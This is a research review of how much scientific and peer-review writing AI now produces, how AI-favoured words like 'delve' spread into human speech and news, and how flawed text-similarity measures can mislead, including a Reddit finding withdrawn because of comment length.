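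Biomedical papers could have the same problem if their length has grown faster than its earlier trend. Using passages of fixed length avoids it. In December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found AI traces in 68% of 255-word passages from Discussion sections, with one passage from each paper. Because one AI-modified passage makes a paper AI-modified, the share of papers must be at least 68%, whatever their length. This figure still relies on the projection of human vocabulary.

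Surveys provide a check that does not depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues collected surveys from 2023 in which 20% to 27% of researchers said they used AI for tasks such as refining text, close to the estimate of 19% of papers for that year. In mid-2025, over 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI to help with writing. The comparison is rough because surveys count people, papers usually have several authors, and respondents may hide their use. Still, the answers would be hard to reconcile with a true share near 12% of papers, unless most of the respondents who used AI did so for writing that never reached a published paper.

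### Who uses AI most

The share of papers with AI-modified text varies most clearly with a country's main language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that it was 72% in 2025 for countries without an English-speaking majority and 37% for countries with one. South Korea has the highest share (85%), followed by China (82%), while the United States is at 39% and Britain at 28%. Native speakers may be better at deleting the telltale words, which would exaggerate the difference, but She's detector, which doesn't rely on a word list, produced a similar ranking. It flagged a passage in 32% of papers from South Korean institutions, 26% from Chinese ones and 7.4% from American ones.

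The estimated rate of AI-modified writing in South Korea is about twice the US rate in the word-based estimates and four times the US rate in the detector's. Authors who write in a second language may use AI more often and for longer stretches of text, for instance to translate a draft. Within the United States, Gross and colleagues also found AI writing more often in dissertations by students from non-English-speaking countries.

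The amount of AI-associated language also varies with prestige. Siler found more of it in papers from lower-ranked institutions than in those from elite universities, and more at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors. Dissertations from lower-ranked programmes contained AI writing more often. In She's sample, very few papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had flagged passages, and these were usually in the closing remarks or the paragraph on the study's limitations. These journals may edit more strictly, or authors may revise more carefully before submitting to them.

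AI use also seems to cluster in particular laboratories. She found six papers, out of 5,077, that appeared to be entirely AI-generated, then checked 18 other 2025 papers by the same senior authors. The detector classified only two as fully human. The sample is tiny, but if detector errors had produced the original six, the detector should have classified these other papers as human about as often as anyone else's.

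Within computer science, Liang and colleagues found that AI had modified 22.9% of sentences in abstracts by first authors who posted at least three preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in a year, and 20.0% for those who posted fewer. The share was 23.0% in abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, compared with 18.7% in those that did not. Crowded fields, where many teams study similar problems, may push researchers to write faster with AI, or AI may be making the abstracts more alike. Liang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because papers with high and low AI use were about equally similar to papers from 2022 but differed more in their similarity to other papers from 2023.

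AI use also varies between sections of a paper. In December 2025, traces of AI appeared about twice as often in 255-word passages from Discussion sections as in those from Methods. Results sections were in between, at 46%.

### More papers and a weaker signal of quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) studied what happens to researchers' work once they start writing with AI. They used preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 in three repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They counted an author as using AI from the first abstract that showed statistical signs of it, then compared how that author's output changed with how output changed among similar authors who showed no such signs.

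After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers who probably found English hardest. It ranged from 43.0% to 89.3% among those with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 23.7% to 46.2% among those with European names in English-speaking countries.

AI may not have caused all of this. An author becomes an "adopter" only by posting a paper, so the adoption date is likely to fall in a productive period. Someone who posts more papers also has more chances to be flagged, rightly or wrongly. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that when authors adopt AI may depend on their productivity, and that authors who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

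They also tested whether complex prose still indicates good work. They measured complexity by combining sentence length with syllables per word, and quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

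Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak science. The correlation could also arise because complexity in AI-assisted papers partly reflects how much of the text AI wrote, and authors with weaker work may leave more of the writing to it. Either way, polished writing will now often mislead editors who use it as a quick sign of quality.

The references in AI-assisted papers became somewhat more varied. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the increase was not detectable on SSRN, and the works they cited were about four months newer and had slightly fewer citations. This is evidence against AI making everything in science more uniform, since researchers may write in a more similar style while drawing on a wider range of sources.

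### Peer reviews

Peer reviews from four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 provided the first clear evidence of AI use in judging science. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, in reviews where the reviewer reported low confidence, and among reviewers who were less likely to reply to authors' responses. These patterns suggest that reviewers used AI because they were short of time or lacked expertise, but do not show which.

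Three studies of ICLR's 2024 reviews gave different figures, again because they counted different things. Liang and colleagues attributed 10.6% of sentences to AI. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites earlier work that found AI assistance in at least 15.8% of reviews. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and similar ones that a language model wrote. It classified 7.3% of the 2024 reviews as AI-generated, and they think it mainly catches reviews that people barely edited. That share rose to 20% for ICLR's 2025 edition, and from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025 at the journal *Nature Communications*.

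The best-known figure for ICLR 2026 comes from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Pangram has a commercial interest in such results, but its detector classified no ICLR reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated. A separate detector trained by Shen and Wang gave a similar share for the previous edition. It is less certain that AI did all the writing in those 21%, because detectors often classify a human review as AI-written after AI has polished it, as shown by a test of five detectors on more than 50,000 reviews that Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

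Kim and colleagues studied the effect of banning AI in peer review at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to one of two rules. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review. Pangram classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser rule. Because the assignment was random, the ban very probably caused this difference of 15 percentage points, though almost half the reviews under the ban were still not classified as human-written.

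In an anonymous survey afterwards, only 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. Those who broke the ban may have been less willing to respond or to admit using one. The ban also exempted ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, some of which may leave similar traces. Under the looser rule, 91.5% reported using AI, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the rule prohibited. Reviewers often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed, which fits the earlier link with deadlines.

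### Writing outside science

Sound estimates are scarcer for other kinds of writing. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* notes that earlier studies often covered a single kind of text and relied on commercial detectors whose workings are not public, which makes their results hard to compare. The broadest recent figure is Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% of web pages for August 2026. That is well below the shares for biomedical and astronomy papers, but web pages differ greatly in length and purpose, and many are older than ChatGPT. In political speech, the rise of the em-dash in US Congress press releases suggests some AI use, but estimating the share of AI-modified text would require knowing how often politicians' staff and language models each use the mark.

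## The spread of AI-favoured words into human writing and speech

Written text is poor evidence that people have started using AI-favoured words on their own. If "delve" appears in a paper, the author may have picked the word up from ChatGPT, or ChatGPT may have written the sentence. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) therefore examines speech, because people in an unrehearsed conversation choose their words as they talk and cannot paste in AI-written text.

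In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that AI-favoured words such as "significant" had become more common in both. But conference speakers often read from notes, which a chatbot may have helped write, so later researchers looked for real conversation.

### How researchers find marker words

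A marker word is one that has become more common and that models use much more than people did before 2022. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked for both. They listed the words that had become more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and removed those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT write almost 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the 21 words that it used significantly more often than the human authors had. "Mash" doesn't count as a marker word, even though it had become ten times as common, because ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

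Sorting by hand is hard to repeat in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, used a procedure that needs no sorting. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021, cut each in half, and had the OpenAI model GPT-4.1-mini continue the first half. The model and the journalist thus started from the same words, which keeps differences of topic small. Juzek then took a 12-word window from each continuation and counted how many windows contained a given word. If m is the count for the model, h the count for the journalists and N the number of sentences, the log prevalence ratio (LPR) is

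LPR = log{[(m + ½)/(N + 1)] / [(h + ½)/(N + 1)]} = log[(m + ½)/(h + ½)]

"Emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human continuations and 5,180 of the model's. Adding ½ to each count, which avoids dividing by zero when the journalists never used a word, gives a ratio of 5,180.5/16.5, or about 314. The word's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 5.75. A word that both use equally often scores 0. "Additionally", which the model used 421 times and the journalists never used, has the highest score on the English list, 6.74.

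Because the LPR is a ratio, it gives rare words an advantage. "Conservationist" ranks sixth in English, with 31 uses by the model and none by people, which may reflect the sampled stories more than any general habit. Juzek excludes words that the model used fewer than 20 times, but the top 20 can still contain some oddities.

The lists of overused words are similar across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" are among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20. The lists depend more on which company made the model than on the language. In English, the GPT-4.1-mini ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, but only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. Most of this research is therefore about words that OpenAI's models favour, which makes it more relevant to 2023 and 2024,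 when ChatGPT dominated the market, than to the present.

### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

Yakura and colleagues found their 44% rise in "delve" in podcasts. They started with 1.4 million English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026, kept those in which at least two speakers took turns, and then used a program to pick out unscripted talk. To train the program, three people listened to clips from 399 episodes for hesitations, repetitions and fillers such as "um", which are rare when someone reads aloud. The program was right about 90% of the time. The final collection had 824,634 episodes and 737,083 hours of talk.

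The researchers transcribed everything with the same software, because YouTube's own transcripts showed a sudden rise in "um" in 2020 that probably came from a change in YouTube's software. They also had a language model check the meaning of each marker word in context, so that mentions of Taylor Swift, for example, weren't counted as uses of "swift".

To rank words by how much AI favours them, the team asked three early GPT models to polish scientific abstracts and compared each word's frequency before and after. "Delve" ranked highest. The team then took 3,535 words from science and technology podcasts and estimated how much each word's growth changed at ChatGPT's release, relative to its synthetic control. Among the 36 words that GPT favoured most, growth sped up for 28 and slowed for 8, and the change was statistically clear for 13 of the 28 and 2 of the 8. On average, growth in these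 36 words increased by about 7% a year, against about 1% for the whole vocabulary. When the team shuffled the GPT rankings at random, the average increase for the top 36 exceeded 3% in only one shuffle out of 20.

The results for "delve" differ by type of podcast. The table gives its frequency relative to the synthetic control, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
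|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

Yakura and colleagues describe a population-wide shift, but the early rise is clear only in science and technology. It is borderline in business and could easily be zero in the general sample. The evidence is therefore good for people who discuss science and technology in public but weak for everyone else. A separate analysis of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube also found a rise in "delve", but many of those speakers had prepared their words.

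Anderson and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale and chose their podcasts by listening to them. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational shows on science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from each show before 2022 (mostly 2019 to 2021) and after it (2023 to 2025). Of 34 marker words from earlier research, 20 appeared in the podcasts. Fourteen became more common and six less common. The weighted average rise was about 23%.

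For comparison, they tracked 87 synonyms of marker words, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Use of these synonyms rose by about 3% on average, which is within the range of chance, and 42 went up while 45 went down. So the speakers were not simply becoming more formal, because that would probably have increased their use of the synonyms too.

The results for single words are less reliable. "Boast" more than doubled, but only from roughly 9 uses to 23. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from Yakura and colleagues, but in a sample this small the rise could be chance. The two studies also disagree on "crucial", which fell by a quarter in the 17 shows, while Yakura and colleagues found that it rose relative to its synthetic control. They estimated that rise over the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Anderson and colleagues included episodes from 2025, so "crucial" may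 have risen and then fallen. The choice of shows could also explain the difference.

### News in 34 languages

Juzek's study covers far more languages than the podcast studies, but it uses written news. In a collection of about 7 billion words, Juzek compared how often each language's 20 highest-LPR words appeared in 2020–2021 and in 2023–2024. These marker words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average change of +15.1%. Comparison words, which people and the model use equally often, changed by an average of −4.5%.

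Individual languages vary widely around the average. Marker words rose by 89% in Romanian, 71% in German and 26% in English, but fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. All 34 changes are statistically significant, but with this much text almost any difference would be. A more serious problem is that the mix of news sites changes from year to year, and the collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of where each came from. The changing mix could have raised the Romanian figure as well as lowered the Persian one.

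The pattern across languages is more convincing than the result for any one of them. Marker words did better than the comparison words in 28 of the 34 languages. The result does not depend on rare words, since the average rise was still 11.5% when Juzek counted only words that appeared in at least ten of the human continuations. Using the top 50 words instead of the top 20 reduces the average rise to 9.9%.

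### Why language models overuse these words

Models probably don't favour these words simply because the words are common in their training data. Juzek and Ward (2024) compared ChatGPT's abstracts with scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, and found the 21 marker words far more common in ChatGPT's text than in any of the others. OpenAI has not published its training data, so another source could still be responsible, but it would have to be large and unusual.

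Another popular theory is that models picked up words like "delve" from Nigerian English, because AI companies often hire people in Africa to rate their models' answers and "delve" is supposedly more common there. Juzek and Ward searched a collection of English from many countries and found no variety in which the marker words were unusually common. This is a weak test, because most varieties had only about a million words each, and "delve" originally occurred only about three times per million words in the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied.

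The models' architecture is an unlikely cause. Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Llama 2, a Meta model that researchers can inspect. The versions share an architecture, but Meta had tuned only one on sample answers and human ratings. They measured how predictable real abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones were to each version, with lower scores meaning more predictable. With the untuned version, the scores were about the same, at 1.62 for the real abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. With the tuned version, they were 1.05 and 0.89. Something in the tuning had made text like ChatGPT's more predictable to the model, though not necessarily the marker words themselves.

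In a follow-up, Juzek and Ward measured word use directly by having the untuned and tuned versions of the newer Llama 3.2 complete 9,853 abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the untuned version's text and 125 times in the tuned version's, while "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. Of 32 words that earlier studies had linked to AI, 28 were more common after tuning.

Tuning uses both sample answers and human ratings, so either could explain why models favour these words. The evidence that ratings contribute comes from the experiment in which raters compared texts with the same subject and nearly the same length, and chose the one with more AI-favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters treat impressive words as a sign of quality, or that young raters prefer words that were already becoming fashionable, but they tested neither idea.

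One result does not fit well with the theory that human ratings contribute to the overuse. Tuning had boosted "nuanced" more than any other word, yet raters chose the wordier text of a pair only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Perhaps they had learned to recognise it as an AI word. Something similar seems to have happened in the 2024 study, where 201 people in India tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. But if raters now react against words they associate with AI, they are a poor stand-in for those who rated answers before anyone made that association. Human ratings probably do contribute to the overuse, but how much is unknown because the companies do not publish their rating data.

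Less is known about patterns longer than a word. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the "not X but Y" construction that chatbots overuse, and attributes this overuse partly to marketing copy on the web but mainly to human ratings. The paper acknowledges that this explanation is extrapolated from research on single words, because it compares people with tuned models but not with untuned ones.

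### Explanations other than uptake

If people on podcasts use more AI-favoured words, they may have picked them up from AI. There are at least five other possible explanations, and the studies address some of them better than others.

The speakers may be reading a script. Yakura and colleagues used a program to remove most scripted episodes, but it makes mistakes. If a tenth of the remaining science and technology episodes were scripted, those episodes would have to contain "delve" more than five times as often as before to produce the whole 44% rise on their own. Such an increase is conceivable, since "delves" reached 28 times its expected frequency in biomedical abstracts. Anderson and colleagues also report that they could not remove advertisements that hosts read out mid-episode. Scripts might therefore account for part of the rise.

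Scripts cannot explain the experiment in which people reused a chatbot's choice of "mug" or "cup" after the chatbot had gone. Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, so most were not imitating it on purpose. The experiment shows that people pick up a chatbot's words within minutes of a conversation, but not how long the effect lasts or whether it extends to words like "delve" that many people hardly ever say.

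People may have started using these words more often before AI amplified the trend. Almost all of the 21 marker words in the 2024 study by Juzek and Ward were already becoming more common before ChatGPT's release. This earlier rise weakens the study by Anderson and colleagues, which has only two periods. It is much less of a problem for Yakura and colleagues, whose synthetic controls followed the earlier trends closely and who found no similar acceleration at earlier dates. In Juzek's data, which cover ten languages and go back to 2012, the use of selected marker words rose slowly at first and much faster after 2022.

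Some words may have become more common because people are talking about different things. Anderson and colleagues suspect this is true of "align", since guests on technology podcasts now often discuss how to align AI with human values. Yakura and colleagues looked for the largest changes in podcast vocabulary, regardless of what GPT favours, and found that "pandemic" and "vaccine" fell while "gpu" and "python" rose. Use of these words follows the news, and GPT has no special preference for them. "Delve", "boast" and "meticulous" belong to no particular topic, but people might well use "innovative" and "groundbreaking", which are also on the team's list of clear rises, more when the subject is AI.

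A few prolific speakers may account for much of the rise in AI-favoured words in speech. Yakura and colleagues drew on 38,294 shows, none of which supplied more than 0.5% of the episodes. When they removed the ten science and technology shows that used "delve" most, its frequency still rose by half. Anderson and colleagues' result is more vulnerable to this problem because they balanced the number of episodes but not their length, and the *Lex Fridman Podcast* grew from about 21% of the words in the early period to 31% in the later one. That larger share could explain some of the change they found. However, they used the same shows in both periods, so new shows with different speakers cannot explain their result. Anderson and colleagues say a firm causal claim would require following individual speakers over the years and recording how much AI text they see, which neither study does.

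Another possible explanation for the news results is that AI wrote or edited some of the articles. Juzek cannot separate this from people adopting the words themselves and makes no strong causal claim. A comparison with speech suggests that direct AI use matters more than adoption in writing generally. A 44% rise in podcasts is far smaller than a 28-fold rise in abstracts, and Anderson and colleagues also conclude that AI tools probably produced most of the increase in written text. This gives some support to the excess-vocabulary method, which assumes that people have not adopted many marker words themselves. The contrast is even clearer for "underscore", which has been rising in astronomy papers but fell in podcasts relative to its synthetic control.

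### The fall of "delve"

In early 2024, scientists and journalists began to point out that ChatGPT overused "delve". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports that the word soon became less common in the abstracts of new scientific papers, as did several others that had attracted attention. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but few readers would find odd, kept rising. Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" fell in biomedical abstracts from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in the first quarter of 2025.

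Authors could produce this pattern by deleting "delve" from AI drafts, without changing their own vocabulary. The podcasts are therefore more informative about people's own vocabulary. In the podcasts, "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels.

People may have started to avoid "delve" because it made them sound like a chatbot, but ChatGPT was also using the word less. In tests by Yakura and colleagues, polishing a scientific abstract with GPT-3.5 raised the odds that it contained "delve" about 380-fold, compared with 100-fold for GPT-4 Turbo and 40-fold for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made the word slightly less likely than in the human original. GPT-4o became free to use in May 2024, just as "delve" was becoming notorious, so the timing of the word's decline fits both explanations.

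The size of the fall suggests that people were avoiding the word. If they had only stopped hearing it from ChatGPT, its use should have drifted back towards the old level, but in the general sample it ended up 35% below. That estimate depends on a synthetic control built from data before December 2022, and such projections become less reliable after three years. In sports podcasts, use fell by a similar amount without having risen first. Speakers there may have avoided a word they had never adopted, or the projection may be off, and the interval for sports is too wide to tell which.

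### Tests that could settle more

In August 2026, Han set out four predictions that should hold if AI changes human language by changing which words people encounter, and described the evidence that would count against each.

The first prediction is that the words models favour most will spread most among people. The podcast data partly support it. Growth accelerated by about 7% a year for the top 1% of GPT's favourites (a few dozen words), 4% for the top 5% and 3% for the top 10%.

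Version tracking is a more demanding test. When a new model uses a word much more or much less than its predecessor, human use should later change in the same direction, with the largest change among the people who use the model most. If human use regularly changed before the models did, or if heavy users did not change at all, that would be evidence against the theory. Researchers would have to record how often each version uses particular words under fixed conditions, then follow people's speech long enough to detect a delayed response.

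GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the old marker words, so researchers can test whether people will keep using them. A less publicised word such as "boast" would be more informative than "delve", which is notorious. If "boast" declines in speech over the next few years, people were probably relying on repeated exposure to it through ChatGPT, whereas if it stays, they have adopted it. The growing number of rival models complicates this test, but it also allows a comparison between people whose assistants overuse different words.

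Han predicts that, among words that models favour equally, those the public recognises as AI words will be more likely to stall or decline in use. "Delve" and "significant" fit this prediction, but they are only two words, and researchers picked them after seeing what happened. A proper test would rate many words by how widely the public recognises them as AI words, and would account for changes in the models.

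If a model's range of wording is narrower than people's, long exposure to it should make human language less varied, as well as making AI-favoured words more common. So far there is little sign of this loss of variety in speech, where people seem to have added some words without giving up the alternatives. The synonyms that Anderson and colleagues tracked did not decline as the marker words rose, and Yakura and colleagues found no general fall in the words that ChatGPT tends not to use.

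Both teams worry that more than vocabulary could spread this way. Anderson and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might lead people to absorb a model's political or social beliefs, as they may absorb its words. That is possible, but these studies don't test it, and Han warns against reading changes in wording as changes in thought. People can start saying "meticulous" without changing their minds, and they rarely have a reason to resist a harmless synonym, though they often resist an opinion.

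## How similarity between texts is measured and where the measures fail

To measure convergence, researchers have to compare texts with one another. The five common methods are sensitive to different features of the texts, and one of the most popular can mainly reflect their length.

### Style scores and repeated words

The simplest approach is to score each text for some feature of its style and calculate the variance of the scores. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT, and scored both versions for complexity. The variance fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text.

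A measure like this reflects only the features used to compute it. A text about football and a text about tax law can have the same complexity score, and the variance in scores can fall even if the writers disagree as much as before. Sourati and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the polishing had changed the texts' meaning.

Lexical diversity measures detect repetition. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5. N-gram diversity calculates this ratio for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words, then adds the four ratios. A compression ratio measures how much a file-compression program shrinks the combined texts, and repetitive text shrinks more. Self-BLEU compares each text with the others and counts the word sequences they share.

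Most of these scores depend heavily on length, because a long text keeps reusing common words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared news articles averaging 452 words with summaries averaging 52. Journalists wrote both, but n-gram diversity was 2.64 for the articles and 3.16 for the summaries. The paper concludes that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. One crude remedy is to cut every text to the length of the shortest.

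Lexical measures also miss paraphrase. "Raise taxes on the rich" and "the wealthy should pay more" have only "the" in common.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings are supposed to capture similarity in meaning even when texts use different words. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. It first produces a list for each word or piece of a word, taking the surrounding words into account. Many encoders then average these lists into one for the whole text, a step called mean pooling. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.

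Each list can be pictured as an arrow from a fixed starting point, with the numbers as its coordinates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|)

|a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Researchers usually rescale every arrow to length 1 beforehand, so that only the top line, the dot product a·b, is left.

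Suppose three texts have the embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0, 1), all of length 1. The cosine is 0.6 for a and b, 0 for a and c, and 0.8 for b and c. The average is 1.4/3, or about 0.47. For n texts, the general formula for this mean pairwise cosine is

H = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ xᵢ·xⱼ = (|s|² − n)/(n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j, and s is the sum of all the vectors. In the example, s = (1.6, 1.8) and |s|² = 5.8, so H = (5.8 − 3)/6, which is again 0.47. The right-hand version is what makes the measure cheap, because nobody has to compare millions of comments pair by pair.

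When n is large, H is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector, so anything that all the embeddings share raises H, even if it has nothing to do with meaning. Suppose the encoder adds a third coordinate of 3 to every text. The vectors become (1, 0, 3), (0.6, 0.8, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Rescaled to length 1, they have a mean cosine of 0.95. The three texts differ in the same ways as before, but the measure now makes them look nearly identical.

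Encoders differ widely in how similar they rate unrelated texts. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even randomly chosen words had an average cosine close to 1. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, ran the same sentences through three popular encoders and got mean cosines of roughly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, although the three do about equally well on practical tasks such as search. A high baseline therefore doesn't make an encoder useless, but a cosine means little without the encoder's baseline for unrelated texts. This applies to the check by Sourati and colleagues, in which 87% of the comparisons between an original and its polished version gave a cosine above 0.95.

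### Effective numbers and distinct ideas

Even with a good encoder, average dissimilarity can hide large differences in variety. If a collection has k equally common kinds of text that have nothing in common with each other, two randomly drawn texts are of different kinds with probability 1 − 1/k. The average dissimilarity therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the number of kinds goes from two to four, but only from 0.95 to 0.975 when it goes from 20 to 40.

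Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would double in both cases. It starts from a table of the similarities between all n texts, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These show how the variety is divided among independent directions. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For a, b and c, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives a Vendi score of 1.89. This means the three texts are about as diverse as 1.9 texts with nothing in common. Three identical texts would score 1, and three completely dissimilar ones would score 3. But the score is only as reliable as the similarities used to calculate it. Adding the extra coordinate of 3 lowers the score from 1.89 to 1.17.

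Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 embedding-based measures correctly ranked collections that differed in one known component of diversity: the number of topics (variety), how evenly the texts were spread across them (balance) or how far apart the topics were (disparity). Mean pairwise distance, one minus the mean cosine similarity, did well on simulated vectors but only about half as well on Wikipedia sentences. The Vendi score did better on all three components. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, which may be too strong, since it did better with a different encoder. They also found no measure that responded to only one component, so readers cannot tell from a fall in any of these scores what kind of diversity has been lost.

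Counting distinct ideas comes closest to what most people mean by diversity of thought, but it is hard to decide which ideas are distinct. "Tax sugary drinks", "tax fizzy drinks" and "tax unhealthy food" could be one idea, two or three. Friedman and Dieng point out that any count requires someone to supply labels, a similarity threshold or a bin size, and that the result depends on that choice. A simple count also ignores how many people propose each idea. If 99 of 100 people propose one thing and the last proposes another, the count is two, the same as for an even split.

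The way texts are represented can decide the finding, whichever similarity formula is used. Burtch, who found that Kaggle code converged in wording but not in approach, first tested a word-based measure and an embedding-based one on artificial programs that combined five modelling methods with five styles of naming variables. The word-based measure placed programs closer together when they shared a naming style, and the embeddings did so when they shared a method. This test makes the contrast between wording and approach more believable. The contrast is not complete, however, because in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, the programs were also somewhat more alike in the embeddings, by about half as much as in wording.

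### A finding about Reddit that turned out to be about length

The first version of *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology* (Liu, August 2026) reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike around the time of ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Liu studied 6,056,593 comments from 2019 to 2025 on r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, forums where users label their own politics. Liu embedded the comments with DeBERTa, a Microsoft encoder, and calculated the mean cosine similarity between pairs of comments for each group and month.

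Similarity among conservatives in r/AskConservatives had been falling for years, and it was lower on average after ChatGPT's release than before. The reported effect was a rise relative to that trend. In an interrupted time series analysis, similarity among conservatives was 0.0081 higher than it would have been if the earlier decline had continued. The analysis showed no such jump among progressives in r/AskALiberal. The conservative jump appeared in several statistical designs and in monthly, weekly and daily data.

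In the August results, about half of the false dates Liu tried gave a larger conservative jump than the real one. The jump also disappeared when Liu allowed the trend to curve, and among people who had posted both before and after the release. Liu took the lack of a sharp break as a sign that AI's influence had built up gradually, and the lack of a jump among long-standing members as a sign that AI had changed the community's norms rather than individual writers. Both explanations were possible, but so was the simpler explanation that there was no effect.

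In November 2026, Liu withdrew the finding after re-analysing all 6.06 million comments. Liu and Shu trace the error to comment length. The average comment by a conservative in r/AskConservatives shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments are less alike in DeBERTa's embeddings, so similarity fell as comments shrank and levelled off when their length did. This levelling-off showed up in the regression as a false break, as it also did in Liu and Shu's simulated data.

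Longer texts sit closer together partly because the encoder averages across their words. Averaging cancels out much of what is particular to each word and keeps what the words share. Cosine then rescales the result to length 1, which gives the shared part more weight. In the three-text example, a shared coordinate of 2 produces a mean cosine of 0.89, and a shared coordinate of 3 produces 0.95. Gao and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that averaging vectors with randomly chosen others brings them closer together, and that the effect grows with the number averaged. In a collection of 101 vectors, averaging one with nine randomly chosen others gives a result that is, on average, 9% the original vector and 91% the mean of the whole collection.

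Researchers disagree about how much of this bias is due to length itself. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models*, showed that the embeddings of longer texts cluster in a narrow space. They attribute this to attention, the step in which a model mixes information between words. Gao and colleagues argue that the variety of content within a text matters more, because averaging ten sentences that make the same point changes little. If they are right, the size of the bias depends on the texts as well as the encoder, and no standard correction factor will work for all of them.

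Liu and Shu measured the bias directly in the Reddit data. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The mean cosine similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase of 0.064 is about eight times the reported effect of 0.0081. Longer excerpts also contain more content, so the test doesn't isolate length perfectly, but the increase isn't evidence that people came to think alike, because the excerpts came from the same comments by the same people.

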